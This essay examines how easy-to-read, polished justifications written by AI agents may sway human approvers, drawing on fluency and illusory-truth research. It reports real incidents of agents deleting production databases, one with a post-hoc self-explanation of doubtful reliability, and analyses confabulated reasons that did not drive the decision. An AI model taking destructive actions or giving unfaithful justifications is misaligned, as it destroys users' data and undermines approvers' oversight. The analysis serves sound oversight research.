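# Ease of reading as a cue to truth, and polished AI justifications for proposed actions

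## What processing fluency is and why it matters for approving AI actions

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, reads or understands something, and the feeling of that ease. Psychologists have studied its effects on judgement since the 1970s and have found that people tend to rate easily processed statements as truer than difficult ones. This matters for approving the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and operate other software. Agents often have to ask a person, the approver, before they do something risky. The approver may have little to go on except a reason the agent wrote, and language models write smooth, well-ordered prose on almost any subject.

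### A request to delete some records

Suppose an agent has been tidying a company's customer database. It asks to delete 41,200 accounts and gives this reason:

> These 41,200 accounts have had no logins since January 2024 and are therefore inactive. Deleting them will reduce storage costs and make the database comply with the company's retention policy. The change will not affect any active customer.

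The word "therefore" hides a false assumption. The login column records only visits through the website. Customers who use the phone app leave no trace in it, and several thousand of them pay every month. A colleague in a hurry, with the same belief and the same evidence, might have typed this:

> ok to delete 41200 old accts? no logins since jan 24 so theyre dead i think. saves storage + we're meant to clear them out anyway (retention policy). shouldnt hit anyone active

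An approver reading the second version would not have learned about the phone app, which neither version mentions. The typing errors hint that the writer spent twenty seconds on the message and perhaps not much longer on the check, but plenty of people check carefully and type badly. "I think" and "shouldnt" are more useful because they mark the claims the writer is unsure of, so an approver with time for one question would know what to ask about. However, an agent could express the same doubt in perfect prose. Whether this kind of roughness used to help people catch bad requests is an empirical question.

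OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two layers of control. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. In the usual configuration, the agent needs approval to edit files outside its working folder or to run commands that use the network. Requests go to the user by default, although the user can route them to a second AI system or switch the prompts off. One version of the agent's instructions, visible in a code change titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, requires it to attach a one-sentence explanation of why it needs the extra permission, so the system that proposes the action also writes the justification for it.

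A real deletion in February 2026 closely resembled the invented one. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes how he lost a course platform's database, which held two and a half years of student submissions. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and had the agent delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across and did not notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then announced that it would run Terraform's destroy command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that this "looked logical" and let it run.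 The state file now listed the real platform, so the command destroyed it. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

The agent's reason was sound as a general rule, but it rested on an unstated, false belief about which resources the file listed. It is hard to attribute the mistake to polished wording, though. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he saw the command and did not stop it. There was no formal approval step, because he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. He also remembers the wording differently there, with the agent remarking that deleting things one by one was boring. He might have let the command run just as easily if the reason had been casually worded. Earlier that day, he had also overruled the agent's good advice to keep the two projects separate.

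Unsound work can also look fine even without an explanation. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports an account from David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit. An AI assistant there wrote code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but it relied on faulty assumptions about the firm's system and would have crashed the production database.

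### Where the feeling of ease comes from

Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) define fluency as the experienced ease of ongoing mental processes, which include remembering and deciding as well as reading. Two forms matter most for written justifications. Perceptual fluency comes from how a text looks or sounds, including the contrast between letters and background and the legibility of the font. Conceptual fluency comes from how easily the reader grasps the meaning. Schwarz and colleagues' (2021) review, *Metacognitive experiences as information*, lists several sources of conceptual fluency, including a message's complexity and coherence, how well it fits its context, and how often its concepts occur together in ordinary language.

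Ease of reading also depends on the reader. A database engineer will easily read a paragraph that a sales manager struggles to follow. Even for one person, ease changes with the task. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) illustrates this with androgynous faces, which participants process easily when they only have to detect a face, but with difficulty when they have to classify it as male or female. By analogy, an approver may find the deletion request effortless when asking "do I understand this request?" and much harder when asking "how would anyone know that these accounts are inactive?"

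Feelings of ease matter mainly because readers often don't know where they come from. A text can be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the lighting is poor or the arguments are incoherent, and Schwarz and colleagues argue that people are more sensitive to the feeling than to its source. The different sources also feel much alike, which is why their review treats perceptual and conceptual fluency together. (*Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* traces this idea to a 2009 model by Alter and Oppenheimer and questions how far it generalises.) The feeling's influence shrinks or disappears when something draws attention to an irrelevant source. For example, readers who realise that a bad font is making a text difficult stop holding the difficulty against the content.

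One experimental design clearly separates the feeling of ease from the content of what people recall. Participants recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they are. Recalling many examples is hard, and people who struggle with it tend to rate themselves as less assertive than people who recall only a few, even though they have listed more evidence of assertiveness. They don't tend to do this if the experimenter has given them another explanation for the difficulty. Schwarz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 263 experiments on ease of recall.

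People rely more on such feelings when they are poorly motivated, short of time or distracted, and more on content when the topic matters to them personally. An approver with a long queue of requests is probably closer to the first situation. High stakes don't fully protect against this, because someone who is thinking hard may still take the ease with which a thought comes to mind as a sign that it is correct.

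### Five features that travel together

People use "fluent" to mean several different things about writing. One is polish, the surface quality of prose, meaning correct grammar, even tone, clear order and professional wording. Polished prose can still be very hard to read, as a well-drafted insurance contract is. The table shows fragments of the deletion request with one feature changed at a time, as far as possible.

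| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | The request in black type on white | The same words in pale grey type on white |
| Polish | "These accounts have had no logins since January." | "These accounts has had no logins since january." |
| Length | Three sentences of explanation | The same three, plus three more that restate them equally well |
| Expressed confidence | "These accounts are certainly inactive." | "These accounts are probably inactive." |
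| Coherence | "The accounts are inactive, so no customer will notice." | "The accounts are inactive, so the backup runs at midnight." |

The features can never be separated perfectly. The incoherent sentence in the last row also takes longer to understand, since coherence is one of the causes of conceptual fluency, and a grammatical error can slow a reader down. In real explanations, the features vary together much more. A typical model's explanation and a typical colleague's may differ in all five, so if readers accept the model's more often, the comparison alone cannot show which feature is responsible, or whether the model's explanation simply had better content.

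Some researchers do measure the features separately. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests how AI models, not people, judge 180 answers (96 of them incorrect) to questions about images. Its audit scores the accompanying explanations for fluency, readability, vocabulary variety and whether they imply the answer, and human raters assess readability and coherence. One control condition attaches generic text with no content specific to the item, and another attaches an explanation that belongs to something else. Such controls help separate the effect of having any explanation from the effect of its content.

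Coherence deserves some extra suspicion because it is easy to mistake for soundness. The agent's three sentences about the accounts are coherent, each following from the one before, but the argument fails because the first inference depends on a misreading of what one column records.

Uniformity is also distinct from fluency, since only a set of texts can be uniform. *The convergence paradox* distinguishes fluency, which is part of a reader's experience of one item, from the perception that many items follow the same template. An approver could find every request easy to read and still notice, with some unease, that they all sound the same.

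### Mistakes, lies and confabulated justifications

A confabulated justification is a plausible reason that did not produce the decision it explains, given without intent to deceive. Suppose the agent really did select the 41,200 accounts by looking at the login column. Then its reason is an honest mistake: it reports what drove the choice, and what drove the choice was wrong. Suppose instead that the agent copied the list from an old clean-up script and produced the argument about logins only when it had to fill in the explanation. That is confabulation. It would be a lie if the agent had information that the column was incomplete and withheld it in order to get the approval. (How far words like "intent" apply to a language model is a disputed question, but the distinction between a reason that drove the choice and one that did not can do without them.)

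*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) draws the same distinction between a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects how the model reached it, and a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced the model. The second kind can also accompany a right answer. The old script might have listed exactly the accounts that the company ought to delete. When an explanation is faithful, an approver who investigates it may find the model's error. A confabulated explanation removes that check, because the approver is testing an argument that played no part in the choice.

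Reading the model's step-by-step reasoning instead of its summary does not help much either. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such text often reads like a logical derivation but omits factors that affected the answer, and warns that appearing rigorous can raise trust without justifying it.

The same doubt applies to explanations that agents give after an accident. In April 2026 an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the firm's production database in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. When the founder questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) treats this reply as a detailed analysis and says that the agent did not hallucinate. Landymore is warier in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, and notes that an account that depends so heavily on the AI's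 self-diagnosis is not wholly reliable. This caution seems right, because the reply would probably have been just as fluent, contrite and plausible if something other than a guess had caused the deletion.

### Two different harms

Polished justifications could make approval decisions worse in two ways. They could make approvers more likely to accept any request, sound or unsound. Or they could remove differences in polish that had helped approvers notice weak reasoning, so that approvers no longer tell sound requests from unsound ones.

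We can tell these harms apart by measuring discernment, the difference between how a person treats correct and incorrect items. The figures below are invented and assume that half of all requests are unsound.

| Situation | Sound requests accepted | Unsound requests accepted | All requests accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polish | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Higher acceptance only | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
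| Lost difference only | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

In the middle row, the approver lets more bad requests through but still distinguishes good from bad as well as before. In the bottom row, the overall acceptance rate has not changed, so a manager who watched only that rate would see nothing wrong. A general warning to be sceptical could undo the change in the middle row, but in the bottom row it would only lead the approver to reject more requests, both good and bad.

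Much of the existing evidence concerns acceptance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied users who could not verify a model's answers. It found that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations were "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raised acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. This is the pattern in the middle row. But the study compared types of explanation rather than polished and rough wording, so it does not show whether polish had removed any cue that readers once used.

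One of the two harms may also last longer than the other. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that the effects of fluency depend less on its absolute level than on changes in it, or on departures from what the person expects. If this applies to approvals, an approver who sees only smooth requests may get used to them and stop giving credit for smoothness. The lift in acceptance would then fade, but the difference between smooth and rough requests would still be lost, because there would be no rough requests to stand out.

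*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) stresses that language models can supply professional-sounding text regardless of the expertise behind it. However, this deprives approvers of a warning only if rough writing used to accompany weak reasoning often enough to be useful, and if approvers paid attention to it.

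## When ease and polish are evidence of truth, and when they stop being so

People often judge what they cannot observe by what they can. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, illustrate this with the question of whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both. The Germans could pick the city they recognised, which tends to work because newspapers write more about large cities. Relying on recognition fails for Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident. People seem to give recognition less weight when they know that something other than size explains it.

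A cue's validity is how strongly it is actually related to what people use it to judge. Recognising a foreign city's name, for example, is a fairly valid cue that the city is large. Smooth writing may have high, low or zero validity as a cue to sound reasoning, and that validity can change when people start to produce text in a different way.

### Why easy statements feel true

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually occur together. Someone growing up in France hears that Paris is the capital far more often than that Lyon is, so the statement that comes easily is usually the true one. If the link is learned, new experience should be able to change it, and Unkelbach reversed it by training people on statements where the easy ones were false. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries,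 where experienced readers learn that the easy and obvious solution is never the right one.

*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* offers some support for this kind of account. As its title indicates, repetition made information seem truer but could also make it seem more fake. That is hard to explain if ease only makes a statement more appealing.

An older explanation is that people mistake the feeling of having met a statement before for a sign that it is true. Garcia-Marques and colleagues point out that, if so, people who become aware of where the feeling comes from may be able to stop making the mistake. A learned association between ease and truth might be harder to undo. An approver would perhaps need to see many smooth requests that turned out to be wrong, and be told each time which ones they were, before smoothness stopped feeling reassuring.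 Schwarz (2018) emphasises that ease from an irrelevant source raises judged truth, but this is consistent with both explanations, because an irrelevant source could also trigger a learned response.

The referential theory gives more weight to what a person already has in memory. It says that a statement seems true when its parts call up linked, coherent memories. On this theory, the request to delete 41,200 customer accounts would seem true to anyone who has looked after a customer database, because they already associate missing logins, inactive customers, storage costs and retention policies with one another. But an approver who had once helped a customer with the phone app would have a memory that conflicts with the request, so it might seem wrong to them however well it read.

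Ease and coherence usually go together, but a 2017 experiment by Unkelbach and Rom separated them. As Mikell and Powell (2025) describe it in *Illusory implications*, participants read some statements and later judged sentences that contradicted them. They responded faster to the contradictions than to new statements, which suggests the contradictions were easier to process, but they rated the contradictions as less true. If only ease mattered, they should have rated them as more true. However, nobody had warned the participants that the original statements might be false, so they may have believed them, which would have been reasonable.

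Mikell and Powell tried to close this gap with clearer warnings and more distant inferences. In one pair, participants read the false statement that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and later judged whether the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. The two sentences share few concepts, so it is hard to see how reading the first could make the second harder to process. Reading such premises still shifted people's ratings of what followed from them. Ease may well also affect how true a statement seems, but it doesn't look like the whole explanation.

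If approvers accept requests because they are easy to read, correcting the grammar of an unsound request makes it more persuasive. If it matters more that a request fits what the approver already believes, "no logins since jan 24 so theyre dead i think" should be nearly as persuasive as the same claim in perfect prose, because both fit those beliefs equally well.

### Is it reasonable to trust the feeling?

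Reber and Unkelbach argue that it often is. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief counts as justified if it comes from a process that yields true beliefs often enough, and they set the bar at more than half the time. They consider only statements that a person has met before, and they assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. They then apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

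P(true, given fluent) = P(fluent, given true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent, given true) × P(true) + P(fluent, given false) × P(false)]

Because true and false statements are equally likely to be fluent, the probability that a fluent statement is true equals the overall probability that a statement is true. A fluent statement is therefore more likely to be true than false when most of the statements the person has encountered are true.

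Their numerical example assumes that 90 out of 100 familiar statements are true. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged statements they had seen half an hour earlier to be true about 59% of the time, which the example rounds to 60%. At that rate, people would correctly accept 54 of the 90 true statements and reject 4 of the 10 false ones, and so be right 58% of the time. They would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance, if only half the statements were true, and 40% of the time if none were.

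Reber and Unkelbach give some reasons to think that most of the statements people encounter are true. Speakers normally try to say what they believe. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless possible false ones, so no single false figure is likely to be repeated often. A study of cancer information found errors in fewer than 2% of cases, both on Wikipedia and in a professionally maintained database. But reference works are about the most favourable place to look, and the paper concedes that there is no direct evidence on the statements people encounter in general. It also names marketing and political campaigns as exceptions, where people repeat false claims on purpose. The condition that most statements are true seems plausible for everyday facts, but much less so for someone who reads mostly advertisements.

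For an approver, though, I'd-rather-believe-than-not is too low a bar.

Even if 90% of an agent's requests were sound, the approver would still want to know which ones were not. A cue helps with this only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. That ratio is the probability of the cue when the reasoning is weak, divided by its probability when the reasoning is sound. The simplifying assumption in the proof sets the corresponding ratio for fluency at exactly 1. In the 90% example, someone who ignored ease and called every statement true would be right 90% of the time.

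A reviewer's counterexample, which Reber and Unkelbach print in a footnote, shows the opposite case, in which ease is informative but fails the 50% test. In the example, only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true statements are easy to read, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. An easy statement then has about a 25% chance of being true. That is below 50%, but it is so far above the original 0.1% that ease is an extremely informative cue.

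The supporting arguments make a better case for fluency than the proof does. If the true height of the pyramid is repeated more often than any false one, then true statements should be easier to process than false ones, and the ratio is no longer 1. False statements may also fit less well with what people know, although the paper found no evidence on this. Common mistakes are an exception. For example, the familiar inference "no logins, so inactive" comes to mind just as easily in a company where it is false.

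The analysis fits approvals imperfectly in other ways. It treats accepting a falsehood as no worse than rejecting a truth, but wrongly approving the deletion of paying customers' accounts is worse than wrongly refusing it. It also deals with repeated statements, whereas an approver usually sees a given request for the first time. A new request may feel easy to read because it resembles earlier ones, but Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that resemblance to true statements may not make a new statement true.

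### Why polish could reveal competence

Good writing used to take effort, so it could also indicate good reasoning. A costly signal is a feature that indicates a quality because it is harder to produce for those who lack that quality. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) applies this idea, from Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job-market signalling, to cover letters and start-up pitches.

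Suppose that engineers will each spend up to half an hour on a request to get it approved. An engineer who has examined the customer database can write a clear page of reasons in ten minutes, because she has already worked them out. A colleague who has not examined it would need an hour, mostly to find out what the tables contain. That is longer than he is willing to spend, so he sends two hasty lines instead. The approver can tell from the writing alone which of them examined the database.

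The approver can learn something from receiving a page only because it takes one engineer longer to write than the other. If it took everyone an hour, nobody would write it, and if it took everyone ten minutes, they all would. A language model cuts the time to perhaps a minute for both engineers, so both send a page and the approver learns nothing from receiving one. Stafford uses the same theory in *When trusted signals collapse* to explain what happened to an online marketplace once freelancers could produce tailored proposals with almost no effort.

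Polish was never this reliable a signal. A careful engineer writing in her third language may need an hour for a page that a careless native speaker could write in ten minutes. The time she spends on polish has nothing to do with how well she checked her work, and a tool that saves her that time could make her messages a better guide to what she knows.

### A hundred proposals

Another example with invented numbers shows what an approver could lose. Of 100 proposals, 20 are weakly reasoned. The prose is rough in 60% of the weak proposals and 15% of the sound ones.

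| | Rough | Smooth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Before anyone reads a proposal, the odds that it is weak are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Roughness appears in 60% of weak proposals and 15% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them even, so half of rough proposals are weak. Smoothness appears in 40% of weak proposals and 85% of the others, a ratio of about 0.47. That lowers the odds to 8 to 68, so 8 of 76 smooth proposals, or about 10.5%, are weak.

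Now suppose that every proposal is written in smooth prose but the reasoning is no better than before. The ratio for smoothness becomes 100% divided by 100%, or 1, so a smooth proposal is weak 20% of the time, the same as proposals in general. An approver who still uses the old figure of 10.5% underestimates the risk by about half. An approver who has adjusted to 20% is calibrated, but cannot use the writing to tell which proposals are weak.

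The adjustment only partly helps. Suppose the approver has time to check 24 proposals thoroughly, and a thorough check always exposes weak reasoning. Before, checking the 24 rough proposals would catch 12 of the 20 weak ones and let 8 through. Now that no proposals look rough, an approver who still checks only rough ones checks nothing and lets all 20 through. The calibrated approver checks 24 at random, catches about 5 weak proposals and lets about 15 through. To catch 12 again, that approver would have to check 60.

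All this assumes that the new writer reasons as badly as the old ones. If only 5% of its proposals are weak, an approver who accepts all 100 unchecked lets 5 weak ones through, compared with 8 under the old system, which also needed 24 checks. An approver who still assumed a 10.5% risk would now be too suspicious. So losing the cue doesn't have to mean more bad approvals. With these figures, accepting everything unchecked lets fewer weak proposals through than the old system did, as long as fewer than 8% of the new writer's proposals are weak.

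The cue would still have been useful. If the 5% writer's weak and sound proposals were each as likely to read as rough as the old writers' were, checking the rough ones, about 17 in all, would catch 3 of the 5 weak proposals and leave 2. A company deciding whether to replace its old writers should compare 5 bad approvals with 8, while one deciding whether to make an agent's doubts more visible should compare 5 with 2.

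The original loss also depends on how well rough writing had distinguished weak proposals from sound ones. If 30% of weak proposals and 25% of sound ones had been rough to read, the ratio would have been only 1.2, and a smooth proposal would have had an 18.9% chance of being weak. Making every proposal smooth would then raise that chance only slightly, to 20%.

### When AI help makes screening better

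In the example, AI help turned every rough text smooth. Cowgill and colleagues have a more general model, in which help can spread writers out as well as bring them together. A sender writes a pitch, and a receiver tries to infer the sender's expertise from its quality:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

The boost is zero when AI is unavailable and otherwise varies across senders. Effort lowers a sender's payoff, but all senders choose the same amount, so receivers can infer it and subtract it. Receivers also know whether AI is available and how expertise and boosts are distributed, but not the size of any particular sender's boost. The model assumes that receivers, like the calibrated approver, are not naive, so any accuracy they lose comes from having less information.

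The result depends mainly on the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive when more expert senders tend to gain more from AI and negative when less expert ones do. Write V for the variance of expertise, B for the variance of the boost, N for the variance of the noise and C for the covariance. The share of the variation in expertise that a receiver can infer from the pitch is then

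(V + C)² ÷ [V × (V + 2C + B + N)]

Without AI, the share is V ÷ (V + N). The next table gives the share when V and N are 1 and B is 2, the variances in one of the paper's illustrations.

| Situation | Share of expertise that the receiver can infer | Variance of pitch quality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 2 |
| AI, covariance −1 | 0% | 2 |
| AI, covariance −0.5 | 8% | 3 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 25% | 4 |
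| AI, covariance 0.62 | 50% | 5.2 |
| AI, covariance 1 | 67% | 6 |

AI improves screening here only if the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI is above about 0.62. It is not enough for experts to gain slightly more than others, because the boost also varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to expertise. This variation adds noise even when experts and non-experts gain equally on average. At a covariance of −1, the boost on average cancels out what expertise adds, and the pitch becomes useless for screening.

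Cowgill and colleagues also prove that screening improves if the covariance is negative enough, though they doubt that this is common. In that case, non-experts would overtake experts by so much that receivers could treat an impressive pitch as a bad sign. This cannot happen with the variances in the table, because the covariance would have to be below −1.62 and those variances do not allow it to go below −1.41.

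The last column shows that a reader who watches for sameness can miss the problem. In every row with AI, the pitches vary at least as much as they did without it, yet in three of those rows the receiver learns less. Pitches grow more alike only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost. Uniform writing loses the information, but so does a mixture of good and bad writing that no longer tracks expertise.

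An identical boost for everyone would do no harm in this model, because receivers could subtract it. But in the example of the hundred proposals, making everything smooth destroyed the cue because smoothness had a ceiling. Only the rough texts could improve, and those made up 60% of the weak proposals but 15% of the sound ones. Whether real prose has such a ceiling probably depends on the reader. A professional editor may see differences among texts that all look equally polished to a busy approver.

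In one informal test, an expert gained more from AI than a novice did. Cleo Abram, a science communicator with no art training, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made what. Both improved with the generator, but the artist improved more because he or she could write prompts about specific techniques and art history. Cowgill and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments. AI help made screening errors 4–9% more frequent or larger overall, but it improved accuracy for senders from non-English-speaking countries.

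### One model writing every proposal

These arguments are about many people who differ in ability. An approver who reads a rough note from one colleague and a careful one from another learns something about the two colleagues, and can use it to guess whose proposal is sounder. If a single AI agent writes every proposal, there are no differences between authors to detect. The approver can learn from experience whether the agent's proposals are weak 5% or 20% of the time, but that rate doesn't show which ones are weak.

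The writing could still help if the agent wrote differently when its reasoning was worse. People often do, because hurry or ignorance worsens both their checking and their prose. An approver may notice when a normally precise colleague sends a garbled message at the end of the day. There is less reason to expect this of a language model, which can write a fluent paragraph about a table it has never queried about as easily as one about a table it has examined. Its wording might still change in subtler ways, such as by becoming more tentative, but only measurement can show whether it does.

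Mistakes are also distributed differently when one agent writes all the requests. If twenty colleagues send deletion requests, perhaps two of them will misunderstand the login column. An agent that misunderstands it may do so in every request about inactive accounts while getting everything else right. It could be wrong in 5% of its requests overall but close to 100% of those, so its good record on other tasks could wrongly reassure the approver. But an approver who catches the mistake once knows to look for it in other requests of that kind.

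## Experiments on the judged truth of single statements

To test whether ease changes what people believe, experimenters have to make a statement easier to process without changing its content. Most do this by showing it twice, a design Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino introduced in 1977. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, their participants rated the validity of true and false statements, including the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, they rated lists that mixed repeated statements with new ones. They gave the repeated statements higher ratings, even when those statements were false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

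Many later experiments fit the design into a single session. Participants read some statements, do arithmetic or rate photographs for a few minutes, and then judge the truth of a longer list of statements, usually half old and half new. The statements are typically trivia that hardly anyone can check from memory, so participants have little other basis for judging them.

Repetition may matter even though an approver usually sees a request only once, because the claims in it may not be new. By the time the agent asks to delete the 41,200 customer accounts, it may already have called them inactive four or five times in its progress messages.

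### How large the effect is

In 2010, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke published a meta-analysis of 51 studies on repetition and judged truth. They measured the effect as d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. It was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49) when they compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57) when they compared repeated statements with new ones.

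*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) drew on much more data, with 366 effect sizes from 182 studies and 31,184 participants. It estimates the effect at 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44), measured as Hedges' g, which is d with a small adjustment for sample size. If people's average ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.6, an effect of this size would move the average from 3.5 to about 3.7. That would rarely turn a confident no into a yes, but it might matter to an undecided approver.

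The estimate was 0.57 in the supplement by Ye and colleagues before a correction lowered it by about a third, to 0.37. Small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, probably in part because small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The correction fits a line relating each result to its sampling variance and takes the line's prediction for a study with no sampling error. The statistical reviewer who asked for the correction called it pragmatic and conservative, so the true average could be somewhat higher.

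The estimate is also uncertain because many of the original papers don't report the standard deviations needed to calculate an effect size, so the team filled them in with median values. Using minimum values instead moves the uncorrected estimate to 0.65, and using maximum values moves it to 0.46.

The effect also varies widely across studies and conditions. In the uncorrected analysis, the standard deviation of the true effect is about 0.5, nearly as large as the average. The type of statement explains some of this variation. Ordinary statements, mostly trivia, gave an effect of 0.41, but news headlines gave only 0.17, perhaps because people can often recognise a fake headline without relying on how easy it is to read. The effect for a request to delete inactive accounts probably lies between the two, since the approver knows something about the company but can't see the answer directly.

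### Disputes over the coding

The reviewers, whose reports *Nature Communications* released as a *Peer Review File*, had several objections to how the team classified the studies. In the first version, the team recorded a study as giving participants no warning about false statements if its write-up didn't mention one. Two reviewers who worked together pointed out that older papers often omit such instructions. The team then treated these cases as missing data, which affected 162 of the 366 effect sizes for the phase when participants first read the statements, and 259 for the test.

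With the new coding, the effect was 0.34 when people had a warning at first reading and 0.44 when they had none, but the difference was not reliable. Jalbert and colleagues had found in 2020 that such warnings reduce the effect. The new analysis is weak evidence against that finding because it lacks nearly half its data on warnings.

One of the reviewers also objected to the team's assumption that, when a paper didn't report the timing, statements stayed on screen as long in the test as at first reading. The reviewer said this would misclassify their own studies, because participants in such tests often answer at their own pace.

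Another dispute concerned "veracity cues", a category that lumped together labels, feedback and phrases such as "most people know that". The reviewer found the category hard to follow, and its counts were inconsistent. The manuscript gave 40 effect sizes for cues of falsehood in one place and 41 in another, while the subtypes added up to 37. In the supplement, the subtypes add up to 40.

These problems barely affect the average, because every study contributes to it regardless of its category. They matter more for claims about what reduces the effect.

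### Changing ease without repetition

Repetition also leaves people with a memory of having encountered the claim. Experiments that change only how a statement looks or sounds avoid this, so they provide more direct evidence about the effects of polish.

In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in easy-to-read black or hard-to-read yellow on a white background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, participants called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict. They called the easy ones true more often, whether or not the statements were true. The difference was small (d = 0.13), about a third of the corrected estimate for the effect of repetition.

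Other experiments with contrast found effects of different sizes. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015) cites effects as high as 1.65, but the highest come from Unkelbach's 2007 study, in which feedback had just taught participants how to interpret ease. In *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007) found an effect of 0.51 when the contrast changed unexpectedly, with an easy statement following a run of hard ones.

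Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce that finding in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast, and in one condition they added a step to calibrate the colours. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected how true the statements seemed. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so a failure to make reading easier is unlikely to explain the result. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

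Rhyme is another way to change ease of reading. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh reported in 2000 that people judged rhymed aphorisms to be more accurate than unrhymed ones, a result listed in the review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*. Their paper's title, "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", keeps the proverb's meaning but replaces "together" with an unusual word that doesn't rhyme. Removing a rhyme means rewording the sentence, so the two versions may differ in more than ease.

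Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) varied the speaker's accent, which Schwarz et al. class as a source of perceptual fluency. Listeners rated trivia as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent than when the speaker was native. Prejudice could also explain this, although the speakers were only reciting statements that a native speaker had supplied. Listeners who knew that difficulty understanding the speaker might affect their ratings could correct for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

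*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* also reports no effect, in an experiment that added pictures to statements. The pictures had no value as evidence but should have made the statements easier to process. Participants ignored them and judged the statements by whether the source was an expert, a layperson or unknown. An approver knows that a request comes from an agent, and that knowledge might likewise outweigh a slight difference in ease of reading.

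This evidence is much thinner than the evidence for repetition. The contrast experiments are few and contradict one another, and there are even fewer experiments on rhyme and accent. As two of the reviewers in the *Peer Review File* pointed out, a change of colour may ease processing less than repetition does, and a fair comparison would have to match the two. The results therefore don't show that the look of a text matters less than its meaning. The experiments also differ greatly from the deletion request, because they varied features such as ink colour and none tested the effect of correcting someone's grammar or putting a set of reasons in a better order.

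### Lists in which everything is equally easy

In the standard design, participants judge old and new statements in the same list. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, suspected that this mixture produced much of the effect. In two experiments, some participants judged a mixed list in the test phase, while others judged a list of only repeated statements. The effect was strong with the mixed list (reported d = 1.13) and disappeared when every statement was a repeat.

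This matters for uniform polish because ease could work in two ways. Suppose an approver scores requests out of 100 for plausibility and adds 5 points to any smooth one, regardless of the others. If every request becomes smooth, every score rises by 5 and the approver accepts more of them. Now suppose the approver adds 5 points only to requests that are smoother than the rest and subtracts 5 from those that are rougher. In a mixed queue, this opens a 10-point gap between smooth and rough requests. If all the requests are equally smooth, the scores don't change. The vanishing effect favours the second account.

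If approvals work the same way, the bias would be worst for someone who reviews requests from both agents and colleagues. A colleague's sound but misspelt request would look worse next to an agent's well-written but unsound one.

We can't learn from these experiments whether uniform polish also removes a useful warning. Experimenters normally repeat true and false statements equally often, so repetition is no guide to truth, and a participant who stops responding to repetition loses only a bias. In the example of the hundred proposals, however, rough prose was a real sign of weak reasoning.

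People can also judge how easy a statement is to read against expectations that come from outside the list. *Relative Processing Fluency* describes studies in which Hansen and Wänke changed people's expectations just by exposing them to words connected with ease or difficulty. An approver has years of experience with hurried messages from colleagues, so an agent's requests may keep feeling easy to read by comparison for a while, even when they are all alike.

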